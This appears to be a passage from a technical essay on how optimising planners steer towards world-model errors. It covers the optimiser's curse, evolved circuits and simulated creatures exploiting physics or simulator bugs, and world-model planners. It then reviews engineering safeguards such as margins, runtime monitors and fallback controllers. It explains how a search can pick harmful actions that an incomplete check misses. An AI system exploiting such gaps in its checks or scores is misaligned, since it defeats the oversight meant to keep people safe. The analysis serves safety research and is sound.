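The engineers behind the bridge and booster designs compared a few options, and the mechanism their models left out caused failures when a design grew or the weather turned cold. An AI system that chooses its actions with a world model may score thousands of candidates and carry out the one with the best score. An action can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, so this procedure favours overrated actions even though nobody intends it to.

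The steel rods are a simple example. Suppose a program must design a round rod, 2 m long, that holds 40 kN with as little steel as possible, and its model is "strength = yield stress × area". The program chooses a rod 14.3 mm thick, which buckles at about 1 kN, a fortieth of the load. A designer who had never heard of buckling but used 40 mm rods out of habit would have chosen a safe rod. The program removes all the steel that the formula doesn't require, including the steel that prevents buckling.

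Some of the earlier cases come close to a search that steers towards a model's errors. Moisseiff left out steel that was unnecessary according to the deflection theory, issuers had a reason to look for mortgage securities that the rating models overrated, and attackers who use Rowhammer deliberately search for memory bits they can flip. But a planning program can repeat the search at every step.

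### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed the simplest version of this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who always take the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, and no option has a higher true value. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its own true value.

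For illustration, take 100 actions with the same true value and a model whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all n scores lie below some value v is

G(v) = [F(v)]ⁿ

where F(v) is the chance that a single score does. With n = 100, the highest score is on average 2.5 above the truth. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, are 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. The same arithmetic gives 3.9 for 10,000.

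The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, replacing the original paper's figure of 0.22. The effect is also smaller when the options share the same errors. A study that overestimates the oil in a field makes every plan for developing the field look too good, but this does not favour one plan over another. An omitted mechanism usually affects some actions and not others, so it changes the ranking.

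Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior estimate of the action's value. If the true values of the 100 actions also have a standard deviation of 1, the best score is about 3.5 on average, half of it true value and half error. Halving every score then makes the estimates right on average. Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. The remedy also doesn't change which action is chosen here, because the same action still has the highest score after halving.

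### A rare gap and a wide search

In the example with varying true values, the chosen action really is 1.8 better than one picked at random, and a wider search finds even better ones. The optimiser's curse alone is therefore no reason to avoid searching, but a rare, large error can be.

Suppose one action in 10,000 triggers an omitted mechanism and causes a loss of 100. Suppose also that the model, which has no term for this loss, scores these actions above all others. This is plausible when, as with the thin rod, an action saves money by giving up something that only the omitted mechanism makes necessary. The table illustrates the arithmetic for a planner that draws candidates at random and picks the one with the best score.

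| Candidates searched | Average true value, no omitted mechanism | Chance of choosing an affected action | Average true value, with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% | −62 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 99.995% | −100 |

Searching helps up to about 30 candidates, but searching further does more harm than good. The model's own scores rise all the way down the table, so they don't show when this happens.

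This also weakens the guarantee (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that the model is wrong at any one step, because e is only useful if it describes the actions that the planner selects. If engineers tested 30,000 randomly chosen actions without a surprise, the formula would give at least a 90 per cent chance of 1,000 safe steps. But that figure applies to random actions, and a planner that searches 100,000 candidates per step would almost certainly choose a harmful one at the first step.

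### Circuits that used unplanned physics

Evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them and repeats, has a long record of surprising the people who set it up. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used it to design a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to fit into 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock and no outside components, even though a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, far less than the period of either tone. A computer loaded each of 50 candidate designs onto the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones, and bred the next 50 from the better ones.

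After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which the usual digital description of a chip leaves out. The circuit also made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, taking it outside the ten-degree range in which the circuit had evolved.

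Thompson expected such a circuit to depend on the particular chip, but he tested this only by moving the designs to another part of the same chip. The best design lost about 7 per cent of its score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Bird and Layzell describe a similar experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal, and the search could connect ten transistors in any way. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some other high-scoring circuits used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating stably. The score rewarded a strong signal, and the radio signals were steady enough to pass the two-millisecond test. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody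 unplugged a nearby soldering iron.

Both searches ran on real hardware, so Thompson's circuit actually worked, using physics that a designer would have ignored. The radio scored well because of a weakness in how it was scored. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which influences to include. A search inside a simulation is limited to the physics in the simulation, but it can exploit the simulation's mistakes.

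### Simulated creatures and impossible materials

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects such cases from the researchers involved. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in simulated water. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, which worked well at ordinary speeds but built up errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough energy from these errors to swim at impossible speeds. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

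In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found programs with near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft.

In the case closest to the engineering failures, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and William Punch used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements. The search put all the atoms at the same point. Nobody had tested the model there, since real atoms cannot do this. The physicists corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new result violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Sims, by contrast, was able to fix the bugs, and his creatures then evolved realistic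 ways of moving.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that search can exploit a simulator but not how often it does.

### Planning with learned world models

Newer planners use world models that a neural network has learned from recordings. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the planner's search determines which parts of such a model matter most. Earlier work found that planning steers towards a model's errors in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with the predictions. In one example from Boney and colleagues, the actual result got worse over successive rounds of planning while the predicted result stayed high.

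Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens with published world models. In most of their tests, the planner runs for 30 rounds. Each round samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, and the next round samples new sequences like those. The researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round. In the Wall task, which requires moving through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout.

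| Task | Best success during the search | Success after 30 rounds | After 30 rounds, with actions kept to the range in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 70% |

In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent, and in two of those it failed on none. The model's predicted cost was almost useless for telling failed plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues traced the model's errors on the Wall task to training data whose position labels disagreed with the images, so better data would remove at least some of these errors.

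In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one decision, and it succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials respectively. All the differences came from a single scene, so this is weak evidence that more planning hurts.

Other results point to different causes of failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), more computation helped a planner that worked entirely from its own predictions. It succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it looked five steps ahead, and in 36 per cent when it looked thirty steps ahead with six times as much computation. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates failures of the search from failures of the model's scoring, and cites work in which a planner with a limited budget failed even with perfect predictions. A planner's failure therefore does not by itself show that it exploited the model. The measurements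 of Tian and colleagues are better evidence of exploitation, because the planner found a working plan and then dropped it for one that the model scored higher.

### Whether a check on each action is enough

Optimisation does not weaken a proof that covers every action. If a verifier shows that an action is safe, and the world model is right about that action, then the action is safe whether it came from a careful engineer, a random draw or a search through a billion candidates. The seL4 proof holds for malicious programs for the same reason. The optimiser's curse affects statements about averages, such as "the model is wrong for one action in 10,000", but not statements about every action.

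This is a good argument for verification over testing on random samples, but it holds only if the model covers the action. A planner limited to approved actions picks the one that scores best, so if harmful actions score well, it will choose those that the check misses. Suppose a check rejects 99 per cent of the harmful actions in the earlier example, so that one action in a million is harmful and still passes. A planner that searches 100,000 candidates would choose such an action in about 10 per cent of its decisions, and one that searches 10 million would do so nearly every time. The check lets the planner search a hundred times as many candidates before it chooses harmful actions as often as it would without the check.

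An incomplete check can still help a great deal. Tian and colleagues trained a small separate network to infer the planned actions from the predicted outcome, and penalised plans that did not match. On the Wall task, success after 30 rounds of search rose from 39 to 76 per cent, and planning took at most 3.1 per cent longer. Although the planner was optimising against the check as well as the model, on most problems it did not find a bad plan that passed. But the check compares the model with itself, so if the model has learned from its data that rods never buckle, the planned action and the predicted outcome will agree and the check will miss the error.

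### Limits on the search

Stopping the search at round 11 would have raised success on Wall from 39 to 56 per cent. But Tian and colleagues knew that round 11 was the best only because they had carried out every plan, and stopping early might only have reduced performance on the tasks where planning was sound. In the illustrative table, a planner limited to ten candidates averages 1.1 with a model that has no gap, about a third of what it would average with 100,000 candidates.

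Keeping the planner close to familiar actions has similar drawbacks. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3 per cent of the planned actions had been outside that range before the limit, and the planner still produced bad plans because it combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) searches for corrections near the action that the robot's existing program would take. This reduces the exploitation of model errors without eliminating it, and a narrower search leaves less room to improve on the program.

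*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It lets the planner propose unfamiliar actions, tests their actual outcomes, and retrains the model on the results. The planner's tendency to steer towards the model's errors then helps to find them, much as Feldt's evolved programs exposed the flaw in his simulator. The method requires somewhere safe to try the actions, and a simulator used for this has omissions of its own.

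## Monitors, margins and restricted operation as safeguards

Limiting a planner's search makes it less likely to run into errors in its model, but doesn't remove them. Engineers have older safeguards that can reduce the harm from an error nobody has found. Some make a design stronger than the model requires, and others restrict or stop a system in use.

### Safety factors

A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's predicted failure load to the largest load engineers expect. With a factor of two, engineers design a rod to hold 80 kN if they expect it to carry at most 40 kN. The margin covers weak steel, moderate overloads and small errors in the design formula, and it requires extra material.

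The margin also covers an omitted mechanism if the extra material happens to resist it. The 2 m rod that an optimising program had thinned to 14.3 mm must hold 40 kN but buckles at about 1 kN. Its yield load grows with the square of the diameter and its buckling load with the fourth power, so thickening the rod to multiply the yield load by n multiplies the buckling load by n². A factor of two raises the buckling load to only 4 kN, while a factor of 6.3, which means a rod 36 mm thick, is just enough. Choosing stronger steel instead would leave the buckling load at about 1 kN, because stronger steel is hardly any stiffer.

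The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a margin of about eight against the steady force of the wind on the day it fell, but this did not increase its damping. A margin on the Comet's skin would have worked better, because cracks grow much more slowly at lower stress. On Withey's figures, skin 50 per cent thicker would have slowed the cracks by a factor of about 7.6. As a rough illustration, that would have extended Yoke Peter's life from 1,290 flights to nearly 10,000, but it would also have made the aircraft heavier.

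Mortgage notes could have had a similar margin. In the earlier illustration, a senior note that loses money once 40 per cent of the loans default has about a 3 in 100 chance of a loss after a national fall in house prices. If the junior notes absorb enough losses to protect the senior note until 60 per cent default, the chance falls to about 3 in 10,000. The issuer can add this margin without knowing why the loans might default, but then has fewer AAA notes to sell.

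### Discrepancy terms

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Tony O'Hagan proposed putting the model's error into the equation as an unknown function:

z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement under conditions x, η is the model with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy between the model and reality, and ε is measurement error. The analyst assumes a range of smooth curves that δ might follow, rather than a specific formula, and uses the data to narrow the range.

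Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term, δ, to their model of a machine that loses work to friction. They assumed only that δ was smooth and centred on zero. The estimate of the machine's efficiency became much less certain and no longer got worse with more data. It still missed the true value of 0.65. With measurements at efforts up to 4, the predictions at an effort of 1.5 were correct and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, more data did not help, and the predictions got worse at higher efforts.

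Calibration can miss the true efficiency because the data fix only the sum of the model's prediction, βx, and the discrepancy, δ(x). For any efficiency β, the curve δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx makes that sum match the real output ζ exactly. Nothing constrains δ outside the measured range, so predictions there fall back on the calibrated model. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they built in realistic assumptions that an engineer might know about friction, namely that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows with effort. Extrapolation also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

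Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, claim that their calibration method extrapolates better. They separate the error that remains at the true parameter values from the error that wrong values cause, and assume that the first averages to a known number, usually zero, over a chosen range. In a simulated test with a true value of 2.5, their average squared error was about 0.0001, compared with 0.24 for the Kennedy–O'Hagan method. The assumption was exactly true in that test, but the method also did well in another test where the assumption was false.

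Li and Xiong used measurements of chip-making mirrors heated to at most 400 degrees to predict how the mirrors degrade at higher temperatures. They report much better predictions than existing methods. The measurements came from a lithography company and are published only in altered form for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

A discrepancy term works best when the missing mechanism already affects the data, as friction does. An analyst who estimated the term from tests on short steel rods would give the 2 m rod a strength of 78.5 kN, plus or minus a few kilonewtons. To include the true value of 3.9 kN, the analyst would have to allow for an error of about 75 kN without any evidence for it.

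### Small steps and tests to destruction

Flutter engineers raise an aircraft's permitted speed in stages. At each speed, they shake the wing and measure how quickly the motion dies away, and they allow a higher speed only if enough damping remains. If the damping ratio is 3 per cent at 300 knots, 2.5 per cent at 320 and 2 per cent at 340, a straight line through these points reaches zero at 420 knots, so the engineers would set the limit well below that. In some types of flutter, the damping disappears within a few knots, and the line then overestimates the speed at which flutter begins.

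To reveal the Electra's whirl flutter, the stages would have had to include damage to the engine mounts as well as speed.

When strength falls smoothly past a threshold, a safety factor can cover the loss if designs are scaled up in small steps. Beyond 444 mm, the strength of an ideal rod falls with the square of its length. If each new rod is r times as long as the last, the first one past the threshold is weaker than predicted by a factor of at most r². A safety factor of 1.5 therefore covers steps of up to 22 per cent, and twelve such steps lead from 200 mm to 2 m. An engineer who doubled the length each time would go from 400 mm to 800 mm, where the rod has less than a third of its predicted strength. Real rods weaken before the threshold, which uses up some of the margin but gives an earlier warning, whereas thresholds in software give none.

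Staged operation is useful only if a bad result at one stage stops the next. NASA accepted more O-ring damage after each flight that survived it. A rule against launching below 66 °F, the temperature of the coldest flight without O-ring damage, would have prevented four earlier launches as well as Challenger's last.

A proof test shows that a structure survives a given load, while a test to destruction shows where and how it breaks. If de Havilland had sacrificed one airframe like Yoke Uncle, cycling its cabin until it burst at 3,057 cycles, and had divided that number by nine to allow for natural variation, it would have cleared the Comet for about 340 flights. Both aircraft lost in 1954 had flown far more than that.

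But such a test reveals only the mechanisms that its conditions trigger. In the example, every short rod broke and none buckled. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, as the two very different counts of flipped bits on the same graphics card showed.

### Independent models

A second model can expose an omission in the first if the two omit different mechanisms. Suppose each model omits one dangerous mechanism in 100. If the omissions are independent, both models omit about one in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's omissions come from a shared source, such as the same textbook, both omit about one in 1,000.

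Copies of one model do not protect against physics that the model leaves out. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause failure concern in nuclear control systems, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor rather than repeating the same computation.

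The two models on file for most of the solar plants at Odessa were not independent, because the same owner had supplied both. Prices from banks that all used the copula were not independent either. Condron's list of bridge widths and spans did not rely on the deflection theory, and it singled out the Tacoma design, but Condron still yielded. Someone needs the authority to stop the work when independent models disagree, which was also the aim of "effective challenge" in the 2011 guidance for banks.

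### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor compares what happens during operation with what the model allows. Engineers often pair it with a fallback in an arrangement called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that can halt the system or keep it safe, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and does not need to do the capable controller's job.

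Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the safety proof. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller reads the amount of water x at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. The tank holds m, and the pipes can fill or drain it by at most 1 litre a second. The proof covers any controller that keeps to

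−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

because the tank then cannot fill up before the next reading.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and a sensor reads its level every ten seconds. The tank can fill at up to 0.5 litres a second without overflowing before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer's controller monitor replaces any faster command with a safe one. Their prediction monitor allows for a real flow that differs somewhat from the model's. If engineers think water from elsewhere could add up to 0.1 litres a second, the prediction monitor lowers the limit to 0.4.

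The model monitor uses the old reading to check the new one. At 0.3 litres a second, the model predicts 98 litres after ten seconds, or 99 with the extra flow. A reading of 99.5 would trigger the fallback, which stops the inflow and drains the tank before it overflows, even if nobody knows where the extra water came from. An alarm set at 100 litres would be simpler, but it would go off only when the tank was already full.

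A monitor can partly fill the gap left by a proof about an AI's actions, because it can reveal that the world model is wrong on a particular occasion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts ModelPlex with ordinary Simplex monitors, which check only whether control decisions are safe. ModelPlex also checks whether the physical behaviour matches the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

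The fallback is provably safe only if the real system stays within a stated distance of the model. For example, a fallback that drains a tank at 1 litre a second will not prevent an overflow if water enters at 2 litres a second. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

Fallbacks also limit performance. The capable controller may act only in situations from which the simple one can recover, so a cautious estimate of those situations rules out many useful actions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this loss of performance for mobile robots by providing several fallback controllers and recalculating the region where each one is safe as the robot operates.

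### How much time an alarm leaves

An alarm helps only if the fallback can act before the harm occurs. If a motion doubles at a steady rate,

time left = doubling time × log₂(harm level / alarm level)

The illustrative figures for Tacoma gave a doubling time of 55 seconds. The table assumes that a twist of 13 degrees is dangerous.

| Twist at which the alarm goes off | Time until 13 degrees |
|---|---|
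| 0.1 degrees | 6.4 minutes |
| 0.5 degrees | 4.3 minutes |
| 2 degrees | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 degrees | 21 seconds |

Halving the alarm level adds only 55 seconds, and a very low level would set the alarm off in an ordinary breeze.

The real deck may have given even less warning, since witnesses saw the twisting start almost instantly. If the twist began at several degrees, an alarm would have left well under two minutes to respond. The deck then twisted for about an hour before it fell, which was enough time to get people off, but nobody had a fallback that could save the bridge.

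Comparing the bridge's behaviour with the model would have raised the alarm much earlier, when waves first appeared in the deck, because the deflection theory could not explain them. But the owners had no rule for closing the bridge when its behaviour departed from the theory.

Challenger's booster joint leaked less than a second after ignition, and nobody can shut down a solid-fuel booster once it is burning, so an alarm triggered by the leak could not have helped. A thermometer on the joint and a rule against launching below 53 °F would have helped. Monitoring the conditions instead of the system's behaviour lets operators act before anything goes wrong.

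In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) similarly says that an autonomous vehicle validated only for certain visibility and road conditions must detect when it leaves them and work out what that means for safe driving.

The fallback also has to be fast. In the Iberian blackout, staff had to switch the reactors by hand. The AC lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first listed loss of generation.

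### Models that refuse to predict

Some models calculate the limits of their own reliability. *Reduced-Order Models*, a preprint by the independent researcher Ghosh (2026), proposes a test for models that control critical equipment. For every proposed action, the model must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot.

Ghosh's main example is a system from the early 2010s that controlled the cooling of a data centre. It reduced readings from about 100 temperature sensors to ten numbers or fewer. Before each prediction, it calculated a limit on the error, based on how far the proposed setting was from those already measured. Inside the measured range the limit was a few per cent. Outside it, the limit rose to about ten per cent, with larger errors in places, and after some tens of seconds the predictions no longer counted as reliable. The system cut cooling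 energy by tens of per cent, but the engineers tested it in only one building and would have had to measure some of its constants again to use it elsewhere.

Ghosh knows of no learned world model that can set such limits in advance. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives error ranges with a guaranteed success rate, but the guarantee relies on new cases resembling the ones used to calibrate it. Ghosh suggests letting a learned model propose actions and a simpler, verifiable model approve or veto them.

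Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of other risks. They want the same for AI, but warn that firm guarantees are hard to give because today's systems are so opaque.

A certified range protects only against changes in the quantities it lists. Mulloy took the shuttle booster's 40 °F limit to apply to the propellant and not to the O-rings. Similarly, a range for the steel rods that listed only stress would include the 2 m rod. If it also listed length, temperature and the number of loadings, it would exclude that rod, even if the engineer had never heard of buckling. But engineers couldn't use the model for most new designs until somebody tested them.

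### Reversible actions

Another restriction is to allow an AI only actions that people can undo. Suppose an AI loads the 2 m rod a little at a time. If the rod starts with a bow of 2 mm at its middle, the bow grows to about 9 mm at 3 kN. The strength formula predicts no sideways movement, so a monitor could stop the loading there. The AI would have found a gap in its model, and the rod would spring back when unloaded.

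Calling an action reversible is a prediction, and the omission that makes a model wrong can make this prediction wrong too. A grid operator can order reserve capacity back after an AI has cut it, but cannot undo a blackout that happens in the meantime. Undoing an action can also depend on other people. Banks could sell their mortgage notes until late 2007, when too many holders wanted to sell at once and the market closed.

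Small irreversible effects can add up. The Comet's cabin returned to its original pressure after each flight, but the cracks in its skin were slightly longer. Some useful actions, such as launching a rocket, cannot be undone. A rule that allowed only reversible actions would forbid them, and if the rule made an exception for launches, their safety would depend on the checks made before ignition.
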